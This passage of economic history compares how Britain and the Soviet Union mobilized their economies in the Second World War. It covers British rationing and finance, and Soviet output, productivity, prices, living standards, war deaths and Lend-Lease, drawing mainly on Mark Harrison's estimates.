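Taxes never covered all of the government's spending. In Broadberry and Howlett's figures, revenue paid for 35 per cent of central government spending in 1940 and 52 per cent in 1944. The government borrowed most of the rest from its own citizens and banks, about two-thirds of it through long-term debt.

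Britain controlled inflation better than in the First World War, when prices and the money supply both roughly doubled. Between 1939 and 1945 the money supply doubled again, but prices rose by only about 50 per cent. Traditional accounts give much of the credit to Keynes. Broadberry and Howlett also point to controls on bank lending, the sale of government bonds and rationing. Rationing limited inflation because households that had used up their coupons could not bid up the price of rationed goods, however much money they had.

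### Rationing and the closing of civilian factories

The government had planned how to control food before the war. Harrison notes that food took 60 per cent of working-class spending, and officials had concluded by 1932 that they would have to control its price to prevent inflation. In 1936 Beveridge recommended a food controller with full powers and a separate plan for each foodstuff. By September 1939 the government had 50 million ration books ready. In the First World War it had waited until 1918 to introduce national rationing.

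At first, each person's coupons entitled them to a set quantity of a given food. This suited foods that everyone ate but made little sense for goods that only some people wanted. In 1941 the government added a points system for a limited range of goods. Each person received a number of points to use according to their own tastes, which kept total consumption under control. A shopper with eight points, for example, could buy one tin that required eight or two that required four each.

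By the spring of 1945, rationing covered about half of consumer spending on goods at prewar values, and a third of spending on goods and services together. Broadberry and Howlett report that rationing seems to have worked better in Britain than elsewhere. Some historians credit a stronger spirit of voluntary compliance, but the economists Geoffrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff think the main reason was that Britain put more administrative and legal effort into enforcement. Their explanation fits the rest of the British record, in which officials supervised production as well as sales.

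The government also capped the quantities of civilian goods that manufacturers could sell, through Limitation of Supplies Orders. "Utility" specifications for clothing and other goods set standard designs that saved cloth and labour. Under a scheme called concentration, an industry produced its reduced output in a few factories working near capacity, while the others closed and gave up their workers and space. This took far less supervision, power and floor space than spreading the same output across many half-empty factories.

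Figures from the Federation of British Industries, an employers' association, suggest that concentration released 255,900 workers and 61.2 million square feet of space for munitions and related industries. The space may have mattered more than the labour. The less essential industries lost 953,000 workers in the year to mid-1941, nearly four times as many as the concentration drive released in total, so most of those workers must have left in other ways.

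### What civilians went without

Britain imported 70 per cent of its food before the war, and changes in supply forced changes in the diet. Broadberry and Howlett take their food figures from the official *Statistical Digest of the War*, published in 1951.

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of animal feed | 1939–42 | −94% |
| Imports of butter | 1939–42 | −69% |
| Imports of sugar | 1939–42 | about −67% |
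| Imports of wheat | 1939–42 | about −33% |
| Home-grown grain | 1939–43 | +81% |
| Home-grown potatoes | 1939–43 | +96% |
| Home-produced meat | 1939–43 | −36% |
| Raw cotton used by mills | 1939–43 | −33% |
| Coal output | 1939–43 | −14% |

These figures are for supplies rather than household purchases, and the forces took some of the food, cloth and coal. Civilian clothing therefore probably fell more than raw cotton did. People clearly had less meat, butter and sugar, and got more of their energy from grain and potatoes. Farmers ploughed up pasture because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grass for cattle, and because ships that had carried animal feed could then carry other cargo.

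The economist Mancur Olson argued that free trade before the First World War had left Britain well placed for such a change, because cheap imports had kept British farming small and left plenty of grassland to plough when the imports stopped. Britain had the same reserve of grassland in 1939. Harrison finds that Britain got through the war without a major breakdown in food or power supplies, although it was the smallest of the main Allied powers and one of the most dependent on imports.

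Hancock and Gowing write that the war effort stretched the economy almost to its limits, and employment figures support this. Employment fell to 56 per cent of its prewar level in textiles and to 42 per cent in building and civil engineering. Broadberry and Howlett conclude that austerity was much deeper than in the First World War. Consumption fell from 78.8 per cent of GDP in 1938 to 51.9 per cent in 1943, compared with a low of 60.2 per cent in the First World War.

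Consumption's share of GDP fell partly because GDP was growing and the additional output went to the war, which did not require cutting consumption. Applying the share to real GDP gives a fall in total real consumption of about 16 per cent between 1938 and 1943, compared with about 12 per cent between 1913 and 1917. By this measure, consumption fell only modestly more in the second war than in the first.

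The fall of about a sixth is the better guide to what households gave up in goods, but it leaves out much of the hardship, including longer working hours, bombing and time spent fire-watching. About a million women did voluntary unpaid work, in addition to those with paid jobs. Much of the cut in consumption fell on clothing, household goods and housing, because people had to keep eating but could wear old coats and put off roof repairs for a few years with less immediate harm.

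When Ernest Bevin's Ministry of Labour asked for another two million people in 1941, most government departments thought that finding them would do serious damage. The economists in the War Cabinet Offices thought the burden tolerable and even suspected that the country could do more. The forces and munitions industries did gain another two million people between mid-1941 and mid-1943, as the economists had thought possible. The departments were right, though, that few people would be left to recruit afterwards.

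### Who supplied the war effort

Broadberry and Howlett's figures can be used to estimate where the resources for British war spending came from. At constant prices, government spending rose from 13.5 per cent of GDP in 1938 to 49.7 per cent in 1943, while GDP itself rose by 27 per cent. With 1938 GDP set at 100, government spending therefore rose from 13.5 to 63, an increase of about 50 points.

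| Source of the rise in government spending, 1938 to 1943 | Points of 1938 GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | 27 | 54% |
| Lower consumption | 13 | 26% |
| Lower investment, and more imports relative to exports | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 50 | 100% |

The table is approximate because it combines slightly different measures of GDP and includes civilian as well as military government spending. Its first row is still close to Harrison's estimate that growth supplied just over half of the war spending Britain financed at home.

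Most of the extra output came from putting more people to work. Total employment, including the armed forces, was 16.6 per cent higher in 1943 than in 1938, while the working population had grown by only 6.4 per cent. Most of the difference came from people who had been unemployed. Output per person in work rose by about 9 per cent, and longer hours probably explain some of that. GDP counts soldiers' pay and keep as output, so the 9 per cent is a poor measure of factory productivity.

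The last row covers several things that households noticed less than rationing. Britain built fewer houses and civilian factories and repaired less of what it had. Spending on construction fell from £442 million in 1939 to £290 million in 1944, even though building costs were rising. Foreign supply was probably the largest part. Harrison measures Britain's peak war effort both by the resources it used and by those it financed at home, and the difference implies that about a sixth of what it used came from abroad.

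Britain could not have paid for these imports from its own earnings. By mid-1940 the government was selling assets in North America cheaply to buy American goods, and by early 1941 it had run out of gold and dollar reserves. Lend-Lease supplied American goods without the need for dollars, which also let export industries release workers and factories for the war effort. The value of goods exports fell by almost half between 1939 and 1943, and the quantity fell further because export prices were rising.

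Britain's overseas deficit for 1939 to 1945 was £10 billion. Net government borrowing, mostly from the United States and largely through Lend-Lease, covered £5.4 billion. Britain ran up another £3.4 billion in debts to other countries and sold £1.1 billion of its foreign investments. The United States later forgave the Lend-Lease debt, but Britain still owed the other debts and could not recover the investments.

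The war also reduced Britain's wealth. Broadberry and Howlett add together the destruction on land, the ships and cargoes sunk, the overseas investments sold and the foreign debts, and put the total at 18.6 per cent of Britain's prewar physical and overseas wealth, compared with 14.9 per cent in the First World War. Wartime GDP does not reflect this loss, because GDP does not deduct the wealth that an economy uses up.

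## The Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942, when weapons output rose and the economy collapsed

The Soviet Union had to move resources into war production while its economy shrank by a third, whereas Britain did so while its economy was growing. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and by mid-autumn its forces had taken Kiev, surrounded Leningrad and come close to Moscow. The Soviet working population fell from 86.8 million in 1940 to 54.7 million in 1942, mainly because so many people now lived in occupied territory. Over the same two years, defence industry output rose to 3.7 times its 1940 level.

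### Evacuation and conversion

Many Soviet weapons factories stood in the path of the invasion, and nobody had planned how to move them. Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that before the war it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get so far. Planners went on issuing production targets for factories that Germany had already captured. The army needed far more weapons and soldiers than any plan had allowed for, just to replace its early losses.

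On 28 June Stalin withdrew to a country house near Moscow, demoralized by a week of defeats. Two days later the leadership formed the State Defence Committee, a war cabinet headed by Stalin. A few of its members and other senior officials ran the war economy by personal authority, with little regard for the formal planning system. Lazar Kaganovich, Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Shvernik organized the evacuation of the large munitions factories to the interior, mainly to the Urals and western Siberia. Others, including Anastas Mikoyan and Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed the state planning commission (Gosplan), managed the conversion of civilian industry to war production.

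The evacuation saved equipment that Germany would otherwise have captured, but it was expensive. A factory produced nothing while its machines were on the railway, and workers often had to set the machines up again in remote rural places. Conversion was better prepared than evacuation because of the peacetime plans, which many people began to carry out without waiting for orders from Moscow. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, considers much of this planning superficial or fanciful, but thinks it taught people that they would have to act at once if war came.

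The army lost weapons so quickly that it needed a constant supply of new ones. On average a gun lasted 18 weeks in the field and a combat aircraft three months, so keeping 1,000 aircraft at the front would have taken 4,000 new ones a year. Losses were worst in the winter of 1941, when the army was losing a sixth of its front-line aircraft and a seventh of its guns and mortars in a week.

The table below compares monthly output in 1940 with monthly averages for the whole war, which are Harrison's wartime totals divided by 47 months.

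| Output per month | 1940 | Average, June 1941 to May 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 230 | 2,100 |
| Military aircraft | 700 | 2,800 |
| Guns and mortars | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| Rifles | over 100,000 | 255,000 |
| Shells | over 1 million | up to 11 million |

Soviet munitions output reached a high level within months of the invasion, while German output rose gradually and peaked only in the summer of 1944. The historian Adam Tooze, whom Harrison quotes, thinks that if there was an armaments miracle in 1942, it happened in the Urals, not in Germany.

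### What happened to each part of the economy

Harrison's chapter on the Soviet war economy divides GNP by the sector that produced it. The figures show each sector's value added, meaning its output minus what it bought from other sectors, at 1937 factor cost (1937 prices without indirect taxes and subsidies).

| Billion rubles at 1937 factor cost | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | Change, 1940 to 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
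| Defence industry | 10.5 | 16.8 | 38.7 | +269% |
| Military services | 7.9 | 11.1 | 17.4 | +120% |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 56.5 | 26.1 | −60% |
| Agriculture | 69.9 | 44.1 | 27.4 | −61% |
| Construction | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.2 | −70% |
| Transport and communications | 19.3 | 17.8 | 10.2 | −47% |
| Trade and catering | 11.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 | −66% |
| Civilian services | 46.4 | 42.3 | 28.2 | −39% |
| Depreciation | 13.6 | 14.0 | 11.7 | −14% |
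| GNP | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | −34% |

Defence industry and the armed forces added 38 billion rubles, while the rest of the economy lost 125 billion. Most of that loss cannot have been a transfer to the war. Between 1940 and 1942, the armed forces and defence industry gained 7.2 million people, while the number working elsewhere fell by 39.3 million. These net figures understate the transfer, because the army also drafted civilians to replace dead and captured soldiers. Some 1.75 million soldiers died by the end of 1941, and Germany took millions more prisoner.

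In late 1943, B. Sukharevskii, who ran the Gosplan section responsible for national economic balances, found much the same pattern at current prices when he worked out how the country had paid for the rise in defence spending. *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison 1993) reproduces his figures, which use net material product, the Soviet counterpart of national income, which excludes depreciation and most services. Between 1940 and 1942 net material product fell by 85 billion rubles, while defence spending rose by 56 billion. Extra imports and smaller accidental losses covered 11 billion, so civilian uses had to fall by 130 billion, more than twice the rise in defence spending.

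Within those civilian uses, consumption fell by 36 per cent and accumulation, meaning investment and additions to stocks, by 75 per cent. By cutting investment more than consumption, the government spared consumers part of the burden for the time being. Harrison's own estimate is that gross investment was zero in 1942, because the running down of stocks offset new building and equipment, so total investment did nothing to make up for the buildings and machines that wore out.

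Output of steel and fuel fell by as much as output of consumer goods, so the government had done more than switch factories from consumer goods to weapons. Weapons plants could take more steel only because other users got almost none. Gosplan estimated that 26 per cent of industrial output went to "war needs" in 1940 and 68 per cent in 1942. Its figures for transport were 16 per cent and about 60 per cent.

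### How Harrison built the estimates

Harrison calculated these sector figures from physical quantities because he could not take them from official tables. He used more than 250 product series for industry and agriculture and valued them at prewar prices. Soviet managers had a strong reason to exaggerate the value of their output, because their superiors judged them by it. Quantities of simple goods such as coal were harder to falsify, because claiming output that did not exist was a crime and customers would notice that it was missing.

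Official figures for real output understated both the collapse of civilian industry and the growth in weapons production. A civilian factory could bring out a slightly different product at a higher price, and statisticians would count part of the price rise as extra output. Weapons factories were bringing out better models at lower prices, so statisticians undercounted their output.

The official index of munitions output, with 1940 as 100, was only 186 in 1942, while Harrison's 1989 volume index was 316. Counts of individual weapons also rose faster than the official indexes. According to Harrison, factories made four times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940, but the official index for the aircraft industry rose only 2.4-fold. They made over ten times as many armoured vehicles, but the index for the tank industry only tripled. After 1941 the overall official index moves almost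 exactly with the defence ministry's spending on weapons, so Harrison thinks it measured spending rather than quantities.

The official index of engineering output is also impossible. Harrison (1989), in *Total Output and the Productivity of Labour in Soviet Industry, 1940-1945*, points out that munitions made up about three-fifths of engineering output in 1940 and grew at least fourfold by 1944. Munitions alone would therefore have raised engineering output to 240 per cent of its 1940 level. The official index stood at 158, which would require civilian engineering output to be less than zero.

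Harrison has also revised his own estimates. He writes in *Soviet Munitions Output* that nearly all the underlying information was still a state secret when he made his first munitions index. After the Soviet collapse he could use wartime archives, and he considers the later estimates more reliable. Official estimates also show a fall in total output. They put the fall in net material product between 1940 and 1942 at 34 to 44 per cent, depending on the prices used and when officials made the calculation.

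### How the weapons plants more than trebled their output

The weapons plants had more workers in 1942 than in 1940, but most of the increase in output came from higher output per worker.

| Defence industry | 1940 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, billion rubles | 10.5 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Workers, millions | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Value added per worker, rubles | 6,019 | 14,108 | 18,135 |

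Employment in the defence plants rose by about 57 per cent between 1940 and 1942, and value added per worker rose 2.3-fold, which together give the 3.7-fold rise in output (calculated before rounding). At 1940 productivity, the output of 1942 would have required 6.4 million workers, 3.7 million more than the plants had. The extra workers would have equalled more than three-fifths of the 5.9 million people still working in civilian industry.

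Harrison's chapter gives inconsistent figures for the growth of employment in the specialized defence industry between 1940 and 1944. The increase is "less than half" in the text but 61 per cent in the table, from 1.8 to 2.9 million workers, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The table agrees with the other figures, because output rose fivefold and value added per worker threefold, which implies about 65 per cent more workers. The 61 per cent figure is therefore the better one to use, and higher productivity still accounts for most of the growth in output.

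Some of the gain came from longer hours. Voznesensky reported that manual workers in industry as a whole worked 22 per cent more hours in 1942 than in 1940. If that was also true of the weapons plants, their output per hour nearly doubled in two years.

Weapons plants could raise productivity quickly because most had adopted mass production with interchangeable parts during the 1930s. Engineers trained in craft methods had resisted the change. They liked to improve designs on the shop floor, which kept stopping production and meant that a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. When war came, the army's demand gave the plants long production runs. They made fewer models of tanks and aircraft than German factories did, and more of each. They also had spare capacity, even though the economy as a whole had none.

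By 1943 a weapon cost on average three-fifths of what it had cost in 1940. Higher productivity explains only part of this fall. In March 1942 Mikoyan found that the army was paying several different prices for identical products, some of them far above cost, so the price cuts that followed must have come partly out of the factories' margins. Hours of work are stronger evidence that productivity rose. Voznesensky reported that the labour needed per unit fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many branches of munitions between 1941 and 1943.

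The productivity figures are still less certain than the output figures. No Soviet source gave defence industry employment directly, so Harrison inferred it from the industry's prices and costs. If costs fell less than he assumed, the industry employed more workers and each produced less. Official employment totals for the weapons ministries show a similar trend to his. His 1989 paper puts Soviet output per munitions worker in 1944 at up to 2.4 times the 1940 level, on a measure that rises more slowly than value added. It compares this with Britain, where output per munitions worker rose by about half between 1940 and early 1944, and Germany, where output per worker at least doubled between 1941 and 1944.

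Between 1940 and 1942 value added per worker fell by 18 per cent in civilian industry, 20 per cent in agriculture and more than half in construction. The army had taken men and horses from the farms, and new factory workers lacked experience and often had to wait for supplies. Women's share of state employment rose from 38 per cent in 1940 to 53 per cent in 1942. Because each civilian worker produced less, it took more people to keep up even a reduced supply of food and fuel.

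Output per hour across industry nevertheless rose by 18 per cent between 1940 and 1942, according to the 1989 paper. Harrison attributes all of that gain to workers moving from civilian plants into munitions, where output per hour was rising. If the mix of industries had stayed the same, output per hour would have stagnated or fallen slightly.

In the weapons plants, two-thirds of the wartime increase in value added per worker had already happened by 1942. Sukharevskii argued in 1945 that the war effort of 1941 and 1942 had relied on transferred resources, stockpiles and longer hours, all of which had run out by 1943, and that further growth had to come from higher output per worker and better methods. His account fits the civilian economy better than the weapons plants.

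### Cheap weapons and expensive food

While weapons became cheaper, food became extremely expensive in the collective-farm markets, where farmers could sell their surplus at whatever price buyers would pay. Prices in state shops were still controlled, but the shops had little to sell.

| Prices, 1940 = 100 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 66 | 61 |
| State and cooperative shops | 129 | 148 |
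| Collective-farm markets | 560 | 1,020 |

Prices in these markets had therefore risen about 17-fold relative to weapon prices by 1943. A gun worth 100 sacks of market potatoes in 1940 would have been worth about six in 1943 if both prices had followed these averages.

These price changes explain why Sukharevskii's office arrived at two such different defence burdens for 1942:

| Net material product, billion rubles | 1940 | 1942 at current prices | 1942 at 1940 prices |
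|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 70 | 125 | 128 |
| Everything else | 298 | 204 | 96 |
| Total | 368 | 329 | 224 |
| Defence share | 19% | 38% | 57% |

Defence spending is almost the same in the last two columns, although weapons had become a third cheaper. More than half of the money went on pay, food and clothing for the armed forces, and higher prices for these offset the cheaper weapons. Nearly all of the gap between 38 and 57 per cent comes from civilian goods, whose prices had more than doubled on average. Civilian uses of output fell by 32 per cent when officials measured them at current prices, but by 68 per cent at 1940 prices.

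Harrison thinks the lower share is also informative, because it reflects how scarce civilian goods had become, which limited how much more the government could take. He thinks even 57 per cent is probably too low, because official price indices lagged behind the changes in weapons and civilian goods.

### How much of the economy served the war

Soviet defence spending, at 1937 factor cost, rose from 43.9 billion rubles in 1940 to 101.4 billion in 1942, or from 17 to 61 per cent of GNP. Foreign supply covered about 5 percentage points of the 1942 share. The 61 per cent is Harrison's final estimate, and he gives the same share for 1943. In 1993, while still working on the archives, he had put it at about two-thirds for both years.

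Nearly half of the rise in defence spending from 17 to 61 per cent of GNP came from the fall in GNP. If GNP had stayed at its 1940 level, the same spending in 1942 would have been 40 per cent of it. Lost output cannot explain the rest of the rise, because defence spending itself more than doubled. These figures partly support a criticism of Harrison's work by Russian scholars. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov (2018), in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”*, argue that lost GDP often did more than a country's political system to determine how much of its economy went to war. They also argue that Harrison's comparisons use an overvalued ruble, but this affects comparisons between countries and not his Soviet series in 1937 rubles.

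The share of workers who served the war is harder to measure, because few of them made weapons. A tank factory needs steel, the steelworks needs coal, and the miners need food. Harrison traced these needs with an input-output table. Suppose that the army buys tanks for 100 rubles, that the tank plant spends 40 of them on steel, and that the steelworks spends a quarter of what it receives on coal. The order then calls for 100 rubles of tanks, 40 of steel and 10 of coal, and the calculation continues through the mine's own purchases. In general,

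total output needed = d + Ad + A²d + …

Here d lists what the armed forces buy from each sector, and A records how much each sector buys from every other sector per ruble of its own output.

Harrison began with a table of the economy envisaged in the 1941 plan, which he has made available with his other data in *Soviet GDP in WW2*. He applied it to 27 sectors, changed the defence sector's requirements each year and left out what imports supplied. He then used each sector's value added per worker to convert output into numbers of workers.

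By this estimate, the Soviet Union had 17.3 million war workers and 10.8 million soldiers and sailors in 1942. Together they made up 52 per cent of the working population, up from 16 per cent in 1940. The specialized defence plants employed only 2.7 million people, so more than five people supplied the war effort from elsewhere for every worker in those plants. An incomplete Gosplan count for 1942 included 5.7 million war workers in farming and 5.9 million in industry.

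Other definitions give much lower figures. A British wartime classification counted only soldiers and workers in a broad group of munitions-related industries, and by that measure the Soviet share was 35 per cent in 1942. Employment in those industries fell from 5.0 to 3.8 million as civilian engineering and metalworking lost workers. Because the classification excluded people who grew food for the army or dug coal for the weapons plants, a planner using it would have greatly underestimated how many people the war effort needed.

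The government took so much from these supporting industries that in 1942 they could no longer maintain their own equipment or feed all their workers. Harrison thinks the mobilization threatened to collapse the civilian economy, and with it the supply of weapons. In *The USSR and Total War*, he finds it surprising that the collapse did not come that year.

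## What the Soviet mobilization cost, 1942 to 1945

In 1942 the Soviet Union had 73 billion rubles' worth of goods and services, at 1937 prices, for everything except the war, about a third of what it had used in 1940. These had to cover food and clothing for civilians and the upkeep of the mines, railways and steelworks that supplied the weapons plants. Harrison argues that the mobilization had gone too far. A weapons plant can run for some months with worn machines and hungry workers, but the war was going to last for years.

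Harrison suspects that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to meet both a military and a civilian minimum. The military minimum is the spending needed to replace the army's losses and keep its strength constant. The civilian minimum is the spending needed to keep the population alive and replace worn-out buildings and machines. In 1942 the army and its stock of weapons were growing, while the population and the capital stock were shrinking. Harrison calls his claim a conjecture, and nobody has measured either minimum, but the investment figures support it. *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (Harrison 1993) puts the investment needed to replace a year's wear at nearly 12 billion rubles, and total investment in 1942 was zero or slightly negative.

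Soviet leaders could not have known in advance the minimum that civilians needed. Officials suppressed public complaints and distrusted factories' reports of what they needed. How much hardship people could bear also depended on how long it would last, which nobody knew. With the German army near Moscow, the government took everything it could for the front.

Kazenkov and colleagues describe how such a policy can lead to a spiral. When the army runs short of supplies, the government raises military spending, the economy shrinks further, and supplies run short again. This continues until the state surrenders or finds resources abroad.

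### The turn back towards the civilian economy

By the winter of 1941 Soviet leaders understood that prioritizing the army and the weapons plants was not enough. At first they could only launch emergency programmes for heavy industry and the harvest. The civilian economy gained priority during 1942, but policy became coherent only after the victory at Stalingrad that winter, when output began to recover and more foreign aid arrived. Harrison thinks the better planning of 1943 was more a result of these successes than their cause.

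| Billion rubles at 1937 factor cost | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 253.9 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
| Net imports, mostly aid | 0.0 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Defence spending | 43.9 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
| Civilian uses | 210.0 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 126.0 |
| Defence, % of GNP | 17 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Defence less net imports, % of GNP | 17 | 56 | 51 | 43 |

The total available for all uses rose by 30 billion rubles in 1943 and by another 39 billion in 1944. Defence received 12 billion of the first increase and only 4 billion of the second. Part of the recovery came from land the army had retaken, which also brought more people to feed.

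### How close the war effort came to collapse

Harrison models the collapse of a war economy as the result of individual citizens' choices. Each person could serve the state, or could steal food, desert a job or seize property in the hope of keeping it under German rule. A little theft does not threaten the state, because thieves risk punishment and find less to steal as their numbers grow. But theft also takes supplies from the front, which makes defeat more likely. If enough people expect defeat, they have little to gain from loyalty and more reason to seize whatever they can. Beyond that point, theft and the expectation of defeat reinforce each other until the war effort collapses. Lost territory and hunger brought the Soviet Union closer to that point.

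There is evidence that people made such calculations. Crowds rioted and looted in Moscow in October 1941, when they wrongly believed that Stalin had left. Some collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. Looters robbed some of the trains carrying evacuated factories east. The state responded with severe punishments, including shooting people who stole food and soldiers who retreated without orders. Hitler also helped Stalin by deciding to offer Russian peasants nothing, although the peasants did not know this.

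These cases show that the danger was real, but not how large it was. Harrison concedes that nobody can measure how close the economy was to collapse.

### Food, rations and living standards

Retail trade in 1943, including the farmers' markets, was 36 per cent of its 1940 volume. Household consumption per worker fell less, to about three-fifths of its 1940 level. The two figures are compatible because Soviet-controlled territory had a third fewer workers in 1943 than in 1940. If the retail figures cover the same territory, trade per worker fell to about 55 per cent of its 1940 level. Even per worker, Soviet consumption fell far more than total real consumption in Britain, which fell by about a sixth.

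Consumption per worker reached its lowest point in 1943, a year after output did, because the government used some of the new resources to restore investment. Consumption per worker recovered to about four-fifths of its 1940 level in 1944. Food supplies per head tended to get worse even while other conditions improved, because harvests were poor and the population to be fed grew faster than the food supply.

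Official rations covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and state employees, and their size depended on a person's job. Bread provided 80 to 90 per cent of a ration's calories and protein. The state did not guarantee even these rations. Only a privileged minority of essential workers could have lived on them alone, and everyone else had to find extra food from allotments, factory farms or the expensive farmers' markets.

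Collective farmers lived on what remained after the state took its share of the harvest, and on what they grew on their own plots. Those with food to sell could earn large sums in the markets, but there was little to buy. In 1942 farming households saved nearly two-fifths of their cash income.

A poor country normally cannot spare enough farm workers for a long war. In the First World War, Russian farmers kept their food while soldiers and city workers went hungry, which helped to bring down the government. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) treats Stalin's command economy as an exception, because the Soviet Union produced more military power than a country of its wealth usually could. It did so by forcing people in the countryside to go hungry too.

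### How many people died, and of what

An expert commission of the Soviet statistical office estimated that 26.6 million more people died because of the war than would have died in peacetime. Michael Ellman and Sergei Maksudov, in a 1994 note on Soviet war deaths, point out that this total may include 2.7 million people who emigrated, which would reduce the number of deaths to 23.9 million. About 8.7 million soldiers died, including several hundred thousand who would have died in peacetime anyway. Civilians therefore account for at least 15 or 16 million of the excess deaths.

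No source reliably divides the civilian deaths between hunger, disease and killing. Harrison attributes "many hundreds of thousands" directly to enemy action. This is probably an underestimate, since German forces murdered Jews and other civilians on a vast scale in occupied territory. German planners also intended to starve 30 million people so that Germany could use Ukraine's food. During the German siege of Leningrad, hunger and related causes killed about a million people, two-fifths of the city's prewar population.

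Death rates away from the front are better evidence of what the mobilization itself did. The recorded rate, which presumably leaves out deaths from enemy action, rose from 18 per thousand people in 1940 to 24 in 1942. In a population of 100 million, that would mean 600,000 extra deaths in a year. In Siberia, far from any fighting, the 1942 rate was 29 per thousand in the towns and 21 in the countryside, even though the countryside had more very young and old people. Cases of typhus, typhoid and tuberculosis also rose sharply that year, until the authorities curbed their spread.

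Harrison thinks the national death rates are incomplete, and elsewhere he writes of millions of hunger deaths. The death rate fell to 9 per thousand in 1945, half the prewar level, but this doesn't show that health improved, because many of the weakest people had already died.

### What Lend-Lease changed

The United States sent the Soviet Union $10.7 billion in Lend-Lease aid during the war, and Britain sent about £312 million ($1.3 billion). By weight, nearly half of the American supplies crossed the Pacific, and most of the rest went through Iran or by convoy to the Arctic ports. The Arctic route was the most direct, but German attacks destroyed about a quarter of what the convoys carried.

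The early shipments were mostly weapons, but from 1943 they were mostly vehicles, machinery, metals, fuel and food. *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945* (Harrison, 2024) lists goods including 427,000 vehicles, 15,000 aircraft, 2.8 million tons of steel and 4.5 million tons of food.

Soviet defence spending was 61 per cent of GNP in both 1942 and 1943, while net imports rose from 5 to 10 per cent. If all the imports went to the war, the defence burden on the Soviet Union's own output fell from 56 to 51 per cent. By Harrison's input-output estimate, the number of Soviet workers supplying the war fell from 17.3 million to 12.9 million, even though the armed forces grew.

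In the table, defence spending rises by 15.8 billion rubles between 1942 and 1944, and net imports rise by 15.1 billion. The increase in foreign supply nearly matched the increase in defence spending, which suggests that almost all of the growth in domestic output was left for civilians and investment.

Nobody can trace where each dollar of aid ended up, because aid of one kind freed resources of another. For example, American tinned food went to soldiers, so more Soviet grain could go to civilians. Harrison estimated in a 1993 paper that about half of the aid went into higher defence spending and half into consumption and investment. That estimate depends on his assumptions about how the government would have spread the cuts without aid, and on early data that put aid at 16 per cent of domestic output in 1943, well above his later figure of 10 per cent.

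Money and machines could not always relieve a shortage. Western observers complained that Soviet officials left imported machinery to rust in railway yards. Harrison thinks this was probably because they lacked buildings to put it in and workers to run it.

### The dispute over how decisive the aid was

Soviet writers long dismissed Allied aid as "only 4 per cent" of output. The figure comes from a 1947 book by Voznesensky, the planning chief, who compared Allied deliveries of industrial goods with the output of Soviet industry. Later writers cited it as a share of everything the country produced during the war. Alexander Gerschenkron objected in 1948 that Voznesensky's comparison relied on years before deliveries had peaked. He also argued that the official exchange rate overvalued the ruble, which made the imports look small, and that Soviet accounts counted some domestic output twice.

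A better argument against the aid's importance is that most of it came late. According to HistoryNet, Western authors generally agreed that too little had arrived to affect the battles of 1941 and 1942. The historian Wynn, in *Lend-Lease*, also thinks it came too late to be decisive, although it made the later German retreat much faster. In his article on the history site Not Even Past, he notes that at the end of 1942 the Red Army faced 193 German divisions, while British and American forces in Africa faced four. More than half of the American shipments, by value, left in the second half of 1943 and in 1944, after Germany had lost at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk.

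On the other side, the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* credits American aid with enabling the Soviet victory. *Western aid for the Soviet Union during World War II*, Havlat's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, concludes that the Red Army would have fought less well without the aid, which would have helped Germany. According to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin told him several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without aid.

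Harrison makes the most careful argument for this side, based on the small deliveries of 1942. The country was already failing to supply its army and keep its civilians alive. Without the extra 7.8 billion rubles, the army would have retreated faster, more civilians would have died, or the capital stock would have shrunk more quickly. He thinks the war in the east would most likely have ended in 1943. From 1943 on, when shortages were less severe, the lack of aid would more probably have slowed the Soviet advance or led to a stalemate.

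This argument has two weak points. More than a third of the American shipments of 1942 left in the last three months of the year, and most of those can hardly have reached the defenders of Stalingrad in time. The early aid also consisted largely of weapons, which Harrison judged in a 1993 paper to be badly suited to the eastern front. British tanks were not rugged enough, and Allied aircraft were often too complicated for poorly trained crews. If those weapons added little to Soviet fighting power, their ruble value overstates what the army would have lost without them.

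The evidence that Allied aid mattered is firmer for 1943 and 1944. Soviet industry could not quickly have replaced American trucks and radios, and without them the army would have relied more on horses and messengers and advanced more slowly. There is therefore much better evidence that the aid shortened the war than that it saved the Soviet Union from defeat. The aid also kept down American and British casualties, since Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting with equipment that their allies helped to supply.

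### The loss after 1945

Harrison estimates that the war destroyed about 25 per cent of the Soviet Union's prewar physical assets, such as buildings, machines and livestock. He lowered the official estimate of 30 per cent to reach this figure. He estimates that the country also lost 18 or 19 per cent of its human assets, meaning the value of its people and their skills. The combined loss was at least 22 per cent.

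GNP per head also fell below its prewar trend, by about 11 per cent of the prewar level on Harrison's estimate. The loss of capital and workers explains less than a quarter of this shortfall, partly because capital and population fell together, which left each survivor with more capital than the 25 per cent loss of capital suggests. The rest is unexplained, and breaks in the data make the estimate uncertain.

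Economists disagree about how long the damage lasted. Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell found that the capital stock would have taken 140 years to return to its prewar growth path. A later study of GNP by T. Syme also found a permanent or nearly permanent loss, equal to six or seven years of growth. But Harrison calculates that output per worker had made up half of its wartime loss after nine or ten years, and about 90 per cent by the mid-1970s.

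The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A country can regain its output per worker without regaining the people it lost, so total output may stay below its prewar path. Harrison also assumes in his recovery estimate that fast postwar growth was a return to a normal trend. If the economy would have grown that fast without the war, the war's effect lasted longer than he estimates.

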